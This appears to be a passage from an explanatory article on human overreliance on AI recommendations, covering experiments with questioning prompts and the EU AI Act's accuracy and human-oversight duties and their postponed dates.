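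Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with questions about changing a step was no better and may have been worse. Participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful, so an organisation choosing between the two kinds by user survey would probably have picked the less effective one. However, Ghosh and colleagues set out to measure overreliance, not underreliance. If the questions also made people reject good drafts, some of the benefit could have come from general suspicion.

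Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which taking people through the AI's work in several steps reduced blind acceptance but could also lead them to rely on the AI too little.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these remedies for high-risk systems, which include many recommenders used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy.

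These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that the duty to describe when a system fails could be more useful than the duty to declare its accuracy, because knowing when it fails could help people decide which recommendations to doubt. Awareness of automation bias protects people less, since the students in the life-support experiments had all heard that the aid could be wrong. The Act also gives providers some choice of accuracy measure, so the provider of a system like the Copenhagen model could declare that it is right on 97 percent of calls, although most of its alarms are false. None of the three articles requires anyone to measure how often users follow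 the system when it is right and when it is wrong.
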